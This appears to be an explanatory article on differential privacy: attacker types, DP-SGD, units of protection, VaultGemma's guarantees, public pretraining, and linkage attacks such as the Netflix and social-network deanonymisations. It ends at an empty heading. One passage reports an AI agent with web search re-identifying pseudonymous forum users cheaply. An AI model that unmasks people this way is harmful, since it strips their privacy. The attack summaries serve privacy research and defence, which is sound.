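# Passive and Active Attackers: What Differential Privacy Does and Does Not Protect Against

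## Passive attackers, active attackers and the promise of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation publishes. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics about confidential databases. The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have since adopted it, and it is now the usual way to train a machine learning model on sensitive records with a provable guarantee. Vendors also advertise it, and in March 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, issued final guidelines to help organisations assess their claims. One example NIST gives is a vendor who guarantees that nobody could re-identify a person in the database. DP protects very well against some attackers and not at all against others, and readers can rarely tell which from the claim alone.

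Three hypothetical hospitals train one classifier on 60,000 patient records, one per patient. They use DP-SGD, the standard method for training with differential privacy, and report ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6, both defined below. A rival company might download the finished classifier and study it. An employee of the network provider might eavesdrop on the traffic between the hospitals. A clerk at one hospital might add invented patients to the records, and a programmer might alter the training code. The first two are passive attackers, who only observe, and the last two are active attackers, who interfere with the training.

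### Watching and interfering

Cryptographers distinguished passive from active attackers long before anyone trained a classifier. A passive attacker copies encrypted messages and tries to read them later. An active attacker changes messages or inserts new ones, sometimes because the altered traffic is easier to decipher. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an active attack as one that tries to alter a system's resources or affect how they operate, and a passive attack as one that tries to learn or use information from the system without affecting its resources. The two attacks require different defences. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading messages, but it does not by itself prevent tampering. Tampering can leave traces for an operator to find, while eavesdropping usually leaves none.

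Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X?*, extended the distinction from messages to published datasets. Companies that shared social network data with researchers typically replaced every name with a random identifier and left the links between people unchanged, hoping that nobody could be identified from the links alone. A passive attacker begins trying to identify people only after the data is released, while an active attacker creates accounts in the network beforehand so that they will appear in the release.

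In the active attack, the attacker opens a few accounts, connects them to one another in a random pattern and links them to the people it wants to find. When the operator publishes the network without names, the attacker recognises its own accounts by this pattern, follows their links to its targets and sees which targets are linked to each other. Backstrom and colleagues call this the walk-based attack, because the attacker finds the planted accounts by moving through the network from one account to the next.

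The three researchers tried this on the friendship links of LiveJournal, a blogging site with 4.4 million users and 77 million links in its main connected part, and found that seven planted accounts were enough. With 20 to 60 outside links per account, which was ordinary for the site, the attack exposed 70 users on average, so the attacker learned whether a link existed between each of 2,415 pairs of users. With 10 to 20 links per account, it exposed 34 users on average. The site's operator would have had trouble finding the planted accounts, because all 734 possible patterns of the kind the attack used already occurred somewhere in LiveJournal. Only the number of links on each account made the planted pattern unique.

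The passive version needs no new accounts. A user and a few friends pool what they know about their own links and use it to look for themselves in the release. Coalitions of three or four often succeeded. The friends can then identify some of their neighbours, usually only a few, but nobody else. They do much better if each of them adds links to chosen targets before the release, a mix of passive and active attack that Backstrom and colleagues call semi-passive.

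LiveJournal's links were already public and the researchers removed the names themselves, so the experiment only imitated an anonymous release. It still undermines the assumption that passive attackers are the weak ones. Active attackers can choose their victims and succeed with high probability in any network, whereas passive attackers cannot choose theirs. But passive attackers break no rules, and the operator has nothing to detect, because the attack involves only ordinary use of the site and later curiosity about the released data.

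Backstrom and colleagues argued against simply blocking these particular attacks, because a real safeguard has to begin by stating what counts as a breach, what the adversary can do and what it already knows. They pointed instead to differential privacy, whose guarantee holds whatever the adversary knows and however much computing power it has.

### Two meanings of "active"

The word has since acquired two meanings, and they collide where several parties train one model, as the hospitals do.

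One definition of passive and active attackers comes from secure multiparty computation, a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such protocols, equates a passive adversary with a "semi-honest" or honest-but-curious one, which follows the protocol but tries to infer more than it should from the messages it sees. An active or malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by tampering with messages, supplying false data or colluding with others. Protocols that withstand active adversaries use tools such as zero-knowledge proofs, which require each party to prove that it followed the protocol without revealing its secrets.

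Machine learning researchers often use "active" in a milder sense than cryptographers do. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (Mazzone, Everts and colleagues, 2024) introduces separate terms because usage is inconsistent. An "ML-passive" adversary only observes legitimate model updates. An "ML-active" adversary influences the model during training so that it leaks more of the other participants' data, for example by feeding it specially crafted inputs. A "crypto-active" adversary is more powerful because it can break any rule of the protocol. A "crypto-passive" adversary may be able to choose any input data, as long as it otherwise follows the protocol. The clerk who invents patients is therefore active to a machine learning researcher but possibly passive to a cryptographer, because the clerk's hospital runs the agreed software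 and sends every message the protocol requires.

Cryptographers disagree about whether an honest-but-curious party may choose its input. Hazay and Lindell (2010), in *A Note on the Relation between the Definitions of Security*, showed that if it may not, a protocol can be secure against malicious parties but insecure against honest-but-curious ones. A protocol counts as secure if an attacker learns nothing from it that they couldn't also learn in an ideal version, where a trusted referee collects the inputs and announces the results. Suppose Ann holds a secret bit x, Ben holds a bit y, and Ben should learn only whether at least one of the bits is 1. If Ann simply sends x to Ben, the protocol is secure against a malicious Ben, because he could have told the referee that y = 0 and deduced x from the answer. But an honest-but-curious Ben must report his real bit. If that bit is 1, the answer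 is 1 whatever x is, so he should learn nothing about x, but the protocol reveals it to him.

*VerifyTL* (2020), a design for collaborative training, attributes the anomaly to the same cause, that a malicious party can tamper with inputs in the ideal setting and a semi-honest one cannot. Hazay and Lindell fix this by letting the semi-honest party change its input too. In practice, whether a system "secure against honest-but-curious participants" covers a hospital that submits invented records depends on which definition its designers used.

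| What the attacker does | In cryptography | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the finished classifier and studies it | passive | passive |
| Follows the protocol but submits invented records | passive, if the definition lets a party choose its input | active |
| Takes part but breaks the protocol's rules | active | active |
| Rewrites other parties' messages in transit | active | usually outside the definition |

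Here, a passive attacker only observes what a system produces or transmits. An active attacker changes data, messages, model weights or code that the system uses. A participant is "honest-but-curious" if it follows the protocol and "malicious" if it does not.

None of these labels specifies the attacker's goal. Mazzone and colleagues distinguish what an attacker can see of the model from what it can do. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, a white-box attacker has every parameter, and a gray-box attacker has some of them. The goal is separate from both. Backstrom's attacker planted accounts, altering the data in order to learn secrets. Someone who plants mislabelled scans so that a classifier will miss tumours also alters the data, but wants a corrupted result and may have no interest in any patient's record. A defence that keeps secrets does not necessarily prevent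 corruption. According to *SoK*, protocols for honest-but-curious parties are designed mainly to keep inputs confidential, because the threat model assumes that nobody corrupts the results. Differential privacy also limits what an observer can learn, and any protection it gives against corruption has to follow from that limit.

### The inequality

A definition of privacy cannot require that nobody learn anything about a person from a release, as Dwork and Roth (2014) explain in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the field's standard textbook. If an analyst believes that everyone has two left feet, any truthful database will correct the belief, and so change what the analyst thinks about each person in it. In a more serious example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that Mr X smokes raises his premium. The study would have cost him this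 money even if he had never taken part.

Differential privacy therefore compares two situations, one with a person's record in the data and one without it, and requires the published result to come out almost equally often in both. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

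The symbols have these meanings:

- M is the whole computation, from the records to the published result, with its random choices. For the hospitals it is the training run, and its output is the classifier's weights.
- D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in exactly one unit of protection, here one patient's record, which is present in one and absent from the other. The inequality must also hold with the two swapped, so that a record can neither raise nor lower a probability by much.
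- S is any event an attacker might look for in the output, such as "the classifier gives Ms A's record a score above 0.9".
- Pr is a probability over M's own random choices. The records are fixed, and the attacker's beliefs do not enter.
- ε (epsilon) sets the largest factor, e^ε, by which the probabilities may differ. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, at ε = 1 about 2.72 and at ε = 8 nearly 3,000.
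- δ (delta) is a small additional slack, for outcomes that break the factor.

The slack δ must be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A computation that publishes each record in full with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing about it, satisfies the inequality with ε = 0. With 60,000 records and δ = 1/60,000, it would expose one complete patient record per run on average. At the hospitals' δ of 10^-6, the average would be 0.06 records.

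M must be randomised to satisfy differential privacy, unless it gives the same answer on every dataset. If a deterministic M gave different answers on two datasets, then changing one into the other a record at a time would change the answer at some step. An attacker who knew all the other records could then tell which of two neighbouring datasets M had used, and so learn the record that differs.

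The inequality has no term for the attacker's computing power or side information, so it holds however much of either the attacker has. But it constrains only the output of M, and it does not prevent correct inferences about people in general. If the hospitals' classifier shows that a visible trait is associated with a disease, anyone can apply that finding to a patient with the trait, whether or not the patient's record was in the training data.

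### One count, worked through

Suppose the hospitals want to publish how many of their 60,000 patients have diabetes. Two exact counts can be enough to expose a patient, even if one alone looks harmless. Dwork and Roth show this with a differencing attack, in which an attacker asks how many patients have a condition, then how many patients not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether Mr X has the condition.

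The Laplace mechanism adds random noise to the count. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale b equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. The sensitivity is the most that one record can change the answer, which is 1 for a count, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1. The density at distance x from the centre is 1/(2b) · e^(−|x|/b), which peaks sharply at the centre and falls exponentially on both sides.

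Suppose the true count is 4,212 with Ms A's record in the data and 4,211 without it, and the hospitals publish 4,213. With her record the noise must have been 1, which has density ½e^-1, or 0.184. Without it the noise must have been 2, which has density ½e^-2, or 0.068. The ratio is e, or 2.72, the maximum that ε = 1 permits. For a published value of 4,200 the ratio is also e, but the value is more likely without her record. For values between the two true counts the ratio is smaller. It never exceeds e, because moving the centre of the distribution by 1 changes its distance from any point by at most 1.

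The noise reduces accuracy only slightly. It shifts the count by more than 3 only about 5% of the time, and its size does not depend on the number of patients, so a count over 60 million people has the same typical error as a count over 60,000. Dwork and Roth give the example of counting how many people in the 2010 US census had each of 10,000 first names. Each person has one first name and so affects only one count. At ε = 1, there is a 95% probability that none of the 10,000 counts is off by more than about 12.

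### Post-processing, composition and group privacy

Under the post-processing rule, anything computed from a DP output, without going back to the private data, is as private as the output itself. The rule holds because any event concerning the result of applying a function f to M's output is also an event concerning M's output, and the inequality already covers every such event. A rival can therefore analyze the hospitals' classifier by any method, for any length of time, without weakening the guarantee.

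Separate releases weaken the guarantee. Under composition, the εs add up and so do the δs. The εs add because the probabilities of seeing two results multiply, and e^ε₁ times e^ε₂ is e^(ε₁+ε₂). If the hospitals publish the diabetes count at ε = 1 and the classifier at ε = 1, the total is ε = 2. Noise also hinders the differencing attack. The difference between two noisy counts at ε = 1 each is 0 or 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, so Mr X's diagnosis stays uncertain, though each further count on the same question makes it less so.

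Group privacy is the guarantee for k records together, such as those of a family. Removing the records one at a time takes k steps between neighbouring datasets. Each step changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from the slack δ, so the factor for the group is e^(kε). The slack grows faster, to k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ. For a family of three in the hospitals' data, the factor is e^3, about 20, and the slack is about 2.2 × 10^-5. The same rule limits what an attacker can achieve by planting k records, but the limit weakens quickly as k grows.

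### DP-SGD, step by step

Training a classifier is a longer computation than counting, but the same approach works. It limits how much one record can affect the result, then adds noise scaled to that limit. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of numbers. Ordinary training, called stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly picks a small group of examples and computes a gradient for each, which is the direction of weight change that would increase the error fastest. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

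Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the private version, DP-SGD, its standard form. One could instead train as usual and add noise to the finished weights. But there is generally no tight bound on how far one record can move those weights, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD controls each record's influence during training:

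1. Draw a random group of records, a "lot", by picking each record independently with probability q. With 60,000 records and q = 0.01, a lot holds 600 records on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each record in the lot separately.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a fixed bound C, scale it down to length C, which amounts to dividing g by max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
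5. Divide by the expected lot size, 600, and move the weights a small step against the result.
6. Repeat T times while a "privacy accountant" keeps track of the total cost, then release the weights and the final (ε, δ).

Clipping bounds the sensitivity of the gradient sum, which, unlike the count, has no built-in bound. A patient with a very unusual record might otherwise have a gradient of any size, but after step 3 adding or removing that patient changes the sum by a vector of length at most C. The noise in step 4 is scaled to hide a change of that size. The random draw also helps, because a record outside the lot has no effect on that step, and at q = 0.01 each record is left out of about 99 steps in 100.

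The ε computed for thousands of training steps depends heavily on the accounting method. Abadi and colleagues took q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10^-5 and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. The best general composition theorem of the time gave ε = 9.34. Their own method, the moments accountant, gave 1.26 for the same training and noise, purely through a better proof. It follows the whole distribution of the privacy loss (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) instead of reducing each step to one worst-case pair of numbers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, describes newer accountants that represent this distribution in more detail and often yield the tightest known bounds.

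The hospitals' target, ε = 1 at δ = 10^-6, is stricter than Abadi's example. In Abadi and colleagues' theorem, the required noise is proportional to the square root of log(1/δ) and inversely proportional to ε. Scaling up from σ = 4 gives 4 × 1.26 × 1.10, or about 5.5, for the same 10,000 steps, and a newer accountant would probably allow somewhat less. In any one direction, the noise is about 5.5 times the most that a single patient can contribute to a step. Six hundred patients whose gradients agree can contribute up to 600C, so the classifier still learns what many patients have in common.

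A model trained with DP-SGD does learn less well. Abadi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 training examples. Without privacy, their network classified 98.3% of test images correctly. At δ = 10^-5, it reached 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. Medical records may behave quite differently from digits, so these figures show the direction of the trade-off more than its size. Training is also slower, because step 2 needs a separate gradient for every record. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as usual. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) still calls DP-SGD the state of the art and names Google and Meta among its users.

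Abadi and colleagues considered a strong attacker who knows the training procedure, holds the model's weights and may control some or even all of the other records. The inequality covers this attacker because it holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including a pair in which the attacker wrote 59,999 of the 60,000 records. The accounting also treats the noisy result of every step as if the hospitals had published it, so the same bound applies to an attacker who followed the weights through all 10,000 steps. However, as *Beyond Membership* (2025) stresses, the bound holds only for the chosen notion of neighbouring datasets, so an ε for adding or removing one record does not automatically apply to any other change.

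### Inside or outside the inequality

The rival who downloads the classifier sees the output of M, and the inequality limits what it can learn from that output. The inequality also covers the clerk's invented patients, because they are records in D, but the bound weakens as their number grows. Protection against the listener depends on what the hospitals send. If they send patient records or unclipped gradients to whoever adds the noise, the listener sees data from before step 4, which the inequality does not cover. The programmer who removes the clipping has replaced M with another computation, to which the proof does not apply, even if the accountant still reports ε = 1. Before doing any arithmetic with ε, a reader therefore has to check whether the inequality covers what each attacker sees or changes.

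## Reading a differential privacy claim: whose data, which release, what total

The hospitals report ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6. The inequality behind those numbers also contains two neighbouring datasets and a computation, and nobody can apply it without knowing what they are. A complete claim has five parts. For the hospitals it might read:

- Unit of protection: one patient's record, after the hospitals have merged the records of anyone treated at two of them.
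- Neighbouring relation: one record added or removed.
- Parameters: ε = 1 and δ = 10^-6.
- Release: the classifier's final weights, and nothing else computed from the records.
- Total: one training run, with no tuning on these records and no earlier release from them.

If any of the other four parts changes, the same ε and δ can stand for much weaker protection.

Few organisations publish all five. In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 DP experts from 10 organisations what a public label for a DP system should contain. The experts agreed that it should include ε, δ and the unit, and seven said that people often overlook the unit. One thought a label would force companies to admit that their "user-level" protection really covers a device, so that somebody with a phone and a tablet counts as two people. Dibia and colleagues also describe a data release that explained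 its unit so confusingly that DP researchers thought the guarantee was weaker than it was, and its makers had to publish a clarification. The sample is small and came mostly from the interviewers' own contacts and a specialist mailing list, but most of the twelve had worked on real government or company systems.

NIST's final *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) address the same problem. They arrange the factors behind a guarantee in a "pyramid", with the privacy parameters at the top and each layer dependent on those below it. They also describe "privacy hazards", common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice. When Near and Darais presented the project in 2023, they gave four examples of hazards: setting and interpreting ε, bugs in the algorithm, noise that distorts results for small groups more than for large ones, and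 a break-in at the server that holds the raw data. The diabetes count illustrates the small-group hazard, since an error of 3 hardly matters in a total of 4,212 but would be half of a total of 6. Readers cannot detect bugs or break-ins from a written claim, because finding them requires inspecting the running system.

### The unit of protection

Suppose the 60,000 records come from 12,000 patients, with five admissions each and one record per admission. The training run is the same as before, and the hospitals can still truthfully report ε = 1 per record. But Ms A has five records, so group privacy gives her ε = 5, and the largest factor by which her data can raise an outcome's probability goes from 2.7 to 148. An outcome with a probability of 0.5% without her records could have a probability of up to about 1.4% with them at ε = 1, and up to 74% at ε = 5.

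The slack in her guarantee, δ, grows too. Summing it over the five steps from "all her records" to "none" gives (1 + e + e^2 + e^3 + e^4) · δ, or about 8.6 × 10^-5. That is slightly more than one divided by the number of patients, 8.3 × 10^-5, and δ should be far smaller than that. These totals are upper bounds, and five dissimilar records may reveal much less than five near-copies. But with only a per-record claim, the hospitals can't promise her anything stronger than these bounds.

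They could repair the claim by keeping one admission per patient and discarding 48,000 records. Or they could make the patient the unit inside DP-SGD by drawing patients instead of records, combining each patient's gradients into one, clipping that to length C and adding the usual noise. At q = 0.01, a lot would then hold 120 patients on average, who could contribute at most 120C, with noise of about 5.5C. In the per-record run, 600 records could contribute up to 600C with the same noise. The noise would therefore be five times as large relative to the largest possible signal, because there are a fifth as many patients as records.

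This is why organisations choose smaller units. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025), which proposes a standard "deployment card" for DP systems, lists a person, a household, a single event, and everything one user did in one day ("user-day" privacy) as possible units. With ε = 1 per user-day, somebody active on 30 days has ε = 30 for the month, and e^30 is about ten trillion. A small unit can still be reasonable where each person contributes only once or twice. Near and colleagues treat protecting everything a user contributed as the safest default.

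### The dispute over collaborative learning

In *Deep Models Under the GAN*, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) called collaborative learning "fundamentally broken" and argued that record-level DP is ineffective against their attack on it. They attacked systems in which each party trains on its own data and shares only some of the model's parameters, optionally with DP noise. The attacker is one of the parties and, during the joint training, trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial samples and a second network judges how real they look, until the samples pass. The shared model can serve as the judge because it is learning what the other parties' data look like. The attacker ends up with samples typical of data that another party meant to keep private.

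The inequality permits this. Suppose only the second hospital treats a certain rare skin disease, and it has 2,000 patients with it. Removing any one of them barely changes the classifier, so ε = 1 holds for each. The classifier still learns from their combined images what the disease looks like, and a malicious hospital could use it to generate a typical lesion. That picture shows the disease rather than any particular patient, much as the study of smoking revealed a fact about smokers in general. A face recogniser is different because every image in a category shows the same person. A typical sample is that person's face, and someone with 50 photographs in the data has ε = 50, which is no protection.

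The reply was to protect everything a participant contributes. Training clips each participant's entire update and adds enough noise to hide it, so the attacker can no longer single out what one participant holds. Hitaj and colleagues had written that record-level DP was not designed to address their attack, so the disagreement was less about the mathematics than about which guarantee such systems should offer.

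User-level protection works much better for a million phones than for three hospitals. Three updates, each clipped to C, add up to at most 3C, so noise of 5.5C would be larger than their sum. The hospitals can protect individual patients instead, but they have to accept that each hospital may learn what the others' patients have in common.

### Added, removed or replaced

Two claims with the same unit can differ in what "neighbouring" means. Under the add-or-remove relation, Ms A's record is present in one dataset and absent from the other. Under the replace-one relation, the datasets are the same size, and any other record can take the place of hers in one of them.

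| Relation | How the neighbours differ | Largest change in DP-SGD's gradient sum |
|---|---|---|
| Add-or-remove | her record is present or absent | C |
| Zeroing-out | her record gives way to a blank with zero gradient | C |
| Replace-one | her record gives way to any other record | 2C |

The last row has 2C because the new record's gradient may point in the opposite direction from the old one. Replacing a record takes two steps, removing one record and adding another, so a guarantee of ε = 1 under add-or-remove implies ε = 2 under replace-one. For the hospitals, the factor rises to 7.4 and the slack to (1 + e) · δ, or 3.7 × 10^-6.

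The doubling is a worst case. Replacing one patient changes the diabetes count by at most 1, as does adding or removing one, so that count has ε = 1 under both relations. The doubling can occur in a table of counts by blood group, because replacing a patient can lower one count and raise another.

The choice between add-or-remove and replace-one matters when an attacker already knows that Ms A was a patient and wants her diagnosis. The attacker compares two versions of her record, one with diabetes and one without. Under add-or-remove, changing one version to the other takes two steps, removing the first and adding the second. At ε = 1, each step can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e, so the guarantee only limits the total change to e^2. Anyone comparing two vendors should therefore convert both claims to the same relation. A vendor that reports ε = 2 under replace-one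 may be running the same computation that a competitor reports as ε = 1 under add-or-remove.

### ε, δ and the rest of the curve

Nobody has settled what ε should be. Near and Darais cited a traditional rule of thumb that ε should be 1 or less, but the experts whom Dibia and colleagues interviewed had limited consensus on normal ranges for some parameters. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that there was no simple answer to how to balance privacy against usefulness.

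The interviewed experts also disagreed about whether the public needs to see δ. One thought practice had converged enough for users to do without it. Another wanted it published so that organisations could not hide a bad value. The second view seems right for anyone who has to judge a claim, because a small ε guarantees little when δ is large.

Even ε and δ together don't fully describe a computation's privacy. Every computation has a whole curve of valid pairs, with smaller δ at larger ε, and a claim usually gives only one of them. Very different computations can share that pair. One might publish a full record with probability 10^-6 and otherwise reveal nothing, while another, such as DP-SGD, leaks a little in every run and almost never a lot. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that standard analyses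 based on a single pair cannot rule out highly accurate attacks on training records.

Gaussian DP describes the curve with one number, μ. Telling two neighbouring datasets apart is no easier than guessing which of two bell curves a number came from, when both have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are μ apart. For a computation of this kind, ε = 1 at δ = 10^-6 corresponds to μ ≈ 0.24, at which the two bell curves overlap almost entirely. An organisation can also publish its noise level σ, sampling rate q and number of steps T, so that others can compute the curve themselves and update it when accounting methods improve.

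### What the total includes

The hospitals usually release more than the weights. To use the classifier, a doctor may need the average blood pressure of the training patients, because the software uses it to rescale each new reading. If the hospitals ship the exact average with the classifier, they have published a second result, this one without noise. An attacker who knew the other 59,999 readings could work out the last one. The same applies to accuracy figures measured on the training patients and to charts of the training's progress.

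If the hospitals retrain every year at ε = 1, a patient whose record stays in the data has a total of ε = 5 after five years, the same as the patient with five admissions. An accountant that covers all five runs together may give a smaller total, but five separate certificates of "ε = 1" don't establish one. An insurer and a national disease registry may also hold the patient's data. Each could publish something at ε = 1, and their losses would add to the hospitals' without any of the three knowing the sum.

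Developers most easily forget to count the privacy loss from tuning. They commonly try many settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each step) or the clipping bound C, keep the best model and report ε for that run alone. But the choice of model also depends on the data, even if nobody sees the discarded models. Suppose one run produces a poor classifier with probability 0.20 if Ms A's record is in the data and 0.54 if it is not. The ratio is 2.7, which ε = 1 allows. If the hospitals run the training twice and publish the better result, the published classifier is poor only if both runs produce poor classifiers. The probability of this is 0.04 with her record and 0.30 without it. That ratio is 7.4, or e^2, so the published classifier no longer satisfies ε = 1.

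For a fixed number of runs, this simple sum is generally the best bound available. Theorists have proved much better bounds for procedures that try a random number of settings and release only the best model, though the privacy loss is still higher than for a single run. The hospitals could avoid this extra loss by tuning on public or invented records, but the best settings for those records may not be the best for their patients.

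Outsiders can rarely check any of this. Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes a project in its main list only if the organisation has published its parameters and unit, and puts projects that merely mention DP at the end. In September 2025 NIST published a draft plan for a public database of these details, contributed by community members, and in early 2026 it expected to finalise the database that year. The database would make individual claims easier to compare, but someone would still have to add up the privacy losses for a given person.

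### A secret in many documents: VaultGemma

The unit of privacy is harder to choose for language models, because their training text is not divided by person. A phone number may appear on one web page or on fifty, and one person's writing may fill thousands of pages.

Google's VaultGemma is a useful case because its developers documented their choices. The one-billion-parameter language model was trained from scratch with DP-SGD and released in 2025. Earlier that year, *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had put the largest DP-trained models at hundreds of millions of parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 under the zeroing-out relation. The unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments), or about 750 English words.

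Those sequences do not follow document boundaries. Google packed several short documents into one sequence and split long ones across several. It also drew documents from its better sources up to seven times in the worst case, though fewer than three times for most sources, and counted repeated sequences as separate units. A passage that appears in one sequence has ε = 2 and a factor of 7.4. A passage drawn into seven sequences has ε = 14 and a factor of about 1.2 million. For a phone number in fifty sequences, ε is 100. The guarantee is therefore strong for text that appears in one sequence but gives almost no protection to text that appears in many, whether or not it is secret.

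VaultGemma's δ also looks large for its training set. The data come to 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences, so δ times the number of sequences is about 1.4, when it should be far below 1. A computation that published each sequence with probability δ would expose one or two of them on average. DP-SGD does not fail in this all-or-nothing way. Sinha and colleagues also report the noise multiplier (0.614), the expected lot size (517,989 sequences) and the number of steps (100,000), so anyone who wants a smaller δ can compute the matching ε. The noise multiplier is about a ninth of the hospitals' 5.5, which is enough because each sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in any given lot.

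Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training data samples and comparing its next 50 with the original. Every earlier Gemma model, trained without DP, reproduced some of the text, but VaultGemma reproduced none, even when they counted near-copies. This is good evidence that the model does not recite passages, but weaker evidence that it has not memorised a phone number that appears in fifty different contexts, since a model could learn the number without copying 50 tokens around it.

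The reported total may exclude the tokenizer and the trial runs used to choose the training settings. Google built the tokenizer, which defines the vocabulary, without DP for earlier models. To choose the settings, the team fitted its scaling laws to many trial runs, with seven learning rates for each combination of model size and noise level. The report does not make clear whether ε ≤ 2.0 counts these runs.

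The guarantee also made VaultGemma much less capable. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it scored 51.8%, compared with 71.3% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size and 51.1% for the somewhat larger GPT-2 from 2019. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it scored 11.2%, compared with Gemma 3's 39.8%. The gap is widest on trivia, probably because many answers appear in only a few sequences, and DP limits what a model can learn from those.

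### Pretraining data that counts as public

Because of this loss, developers often start from a model already trained on web text without DP, and use DP only for the last stage of training, fine-tuning on the sensitive records. The hospitals could build their classifier this way and truthfully report ε = 1 for the 60,000 patients. The accounting treats the web text as public, so the people who wrote it or are mentioned in it have no guarantee.

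Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) questioned the practice in a position paper, *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. They accept that public pretraining greatly improves the results of DP training. Their main objection is that calling such models "private" could harm people and erode public trust in DP. Suppose Ms A once described her illness on a patients' forum under her own name. The hospitals' guarantee covers her record but not the post, which the pretrained model may have memorised. Sinha and colleagues make the same point in favour of training with DP from the start, since fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised and anyone can probe a model whose weights are public.

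The argument that a model adds little to what a search would find, because the data was already on the open web, is fair for an encyclopedia article but weaker for a post that Ms A has since deleted or for details that somebody else published without asking her. Some of the experts in Dibia and colleagues' study wanted a label to list the public information used. The interviewers connect such suggestions with "contextual integrity", the idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that fits the setting in which people shared it.

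Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also warned that the usual benchmarks may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because public web data may poorly represent sensitive fields such as medicine. They added that pretraining helps most with the largest models, which people cannot run on their own devices. A hospital that adopts one may have to send its patients' notes to the company that runs it, and DP in training does not hide those notes from the company.

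## Attackers who only read the published result

A rival that downloads the hospitals' classifier can study it for years and combine it with any other data the rival has bought or collected. The rival is still a passive attacker even if it runs the classifier on millions of inputs, because those inputs don't change the training data or the weights. Passive attackers have identified people in several releases that the publishers thought were anonymous.

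### Linkage

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed everything except the ratings and their dates. It told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't reliably find themselves in the data.

In a linkage attack, the attacker matches a published dataset with another source that contains names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a few film ratings can be enough to identify a person's record in a published dataset of ratings. Its algorithm starts with a few films that the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates, and scores every published record by how well it matches them. Matches on obscure films count for more than matches on popular ones. The algorithm selects the highest-scoring record only if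 its score is well above the second-highest, and otherwise reports no match. With eight films, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within 14 days, it singled out 99% of the records. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

The attack works because each person rates only a tiny fraction of all films, so most subscribers' records resemble no other record in the dataset. For the same reason, small random changes to the ratings would not have stopped it. Narayanan and Shmatikov took their side information from public reviews on the Internet Movie Database, found the Netflix records of known users and uncovered their apparent political preferences. The harm also continues after the release, because anyone who knows which record is Alice's can link her to any new pseudonym under which she discusses the same films.

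*De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) describes an attack that identifies people using only the links between them. The attacker starts from a few accounts that it can already identify in two networks and works outwards, since each identified account helps to identify its neighbours. In a Twitter network with the names removed, the attack identified a third of the users who verifiably had accounts on both Flickr and Twitter, with an error rate of 12%, although less than 15% of their relationships were the same on both sites.

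Backstrom and colleagues found that a passive coalition could identify only some of its own neighbours, while planted accounts could expose chosen victims and were hard to spot. Narayanan and Shmatikov's passive attack needs no planted accounts and works on a much larger scale. They also checked a LiveJournal network and found no group of seven real accounts with both the planted pattern and no incoming links, so an operator could detect planted accounts if real users never linked back to them.

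Older linkage attacks needed structured data, such as tables or networks, or hours of an investigator's time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent that could search the web summaries of what 338 people had written on the forum Hacker News, with names and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These people had linked their forum profiles to LinkedIn, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden. But the attack became possible without any change to the forum posts, so anyone who publishes "anonymous" records today has to guess what matching tools and side information will exist in twenty years.

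### Why other data does not weaken the guarantee

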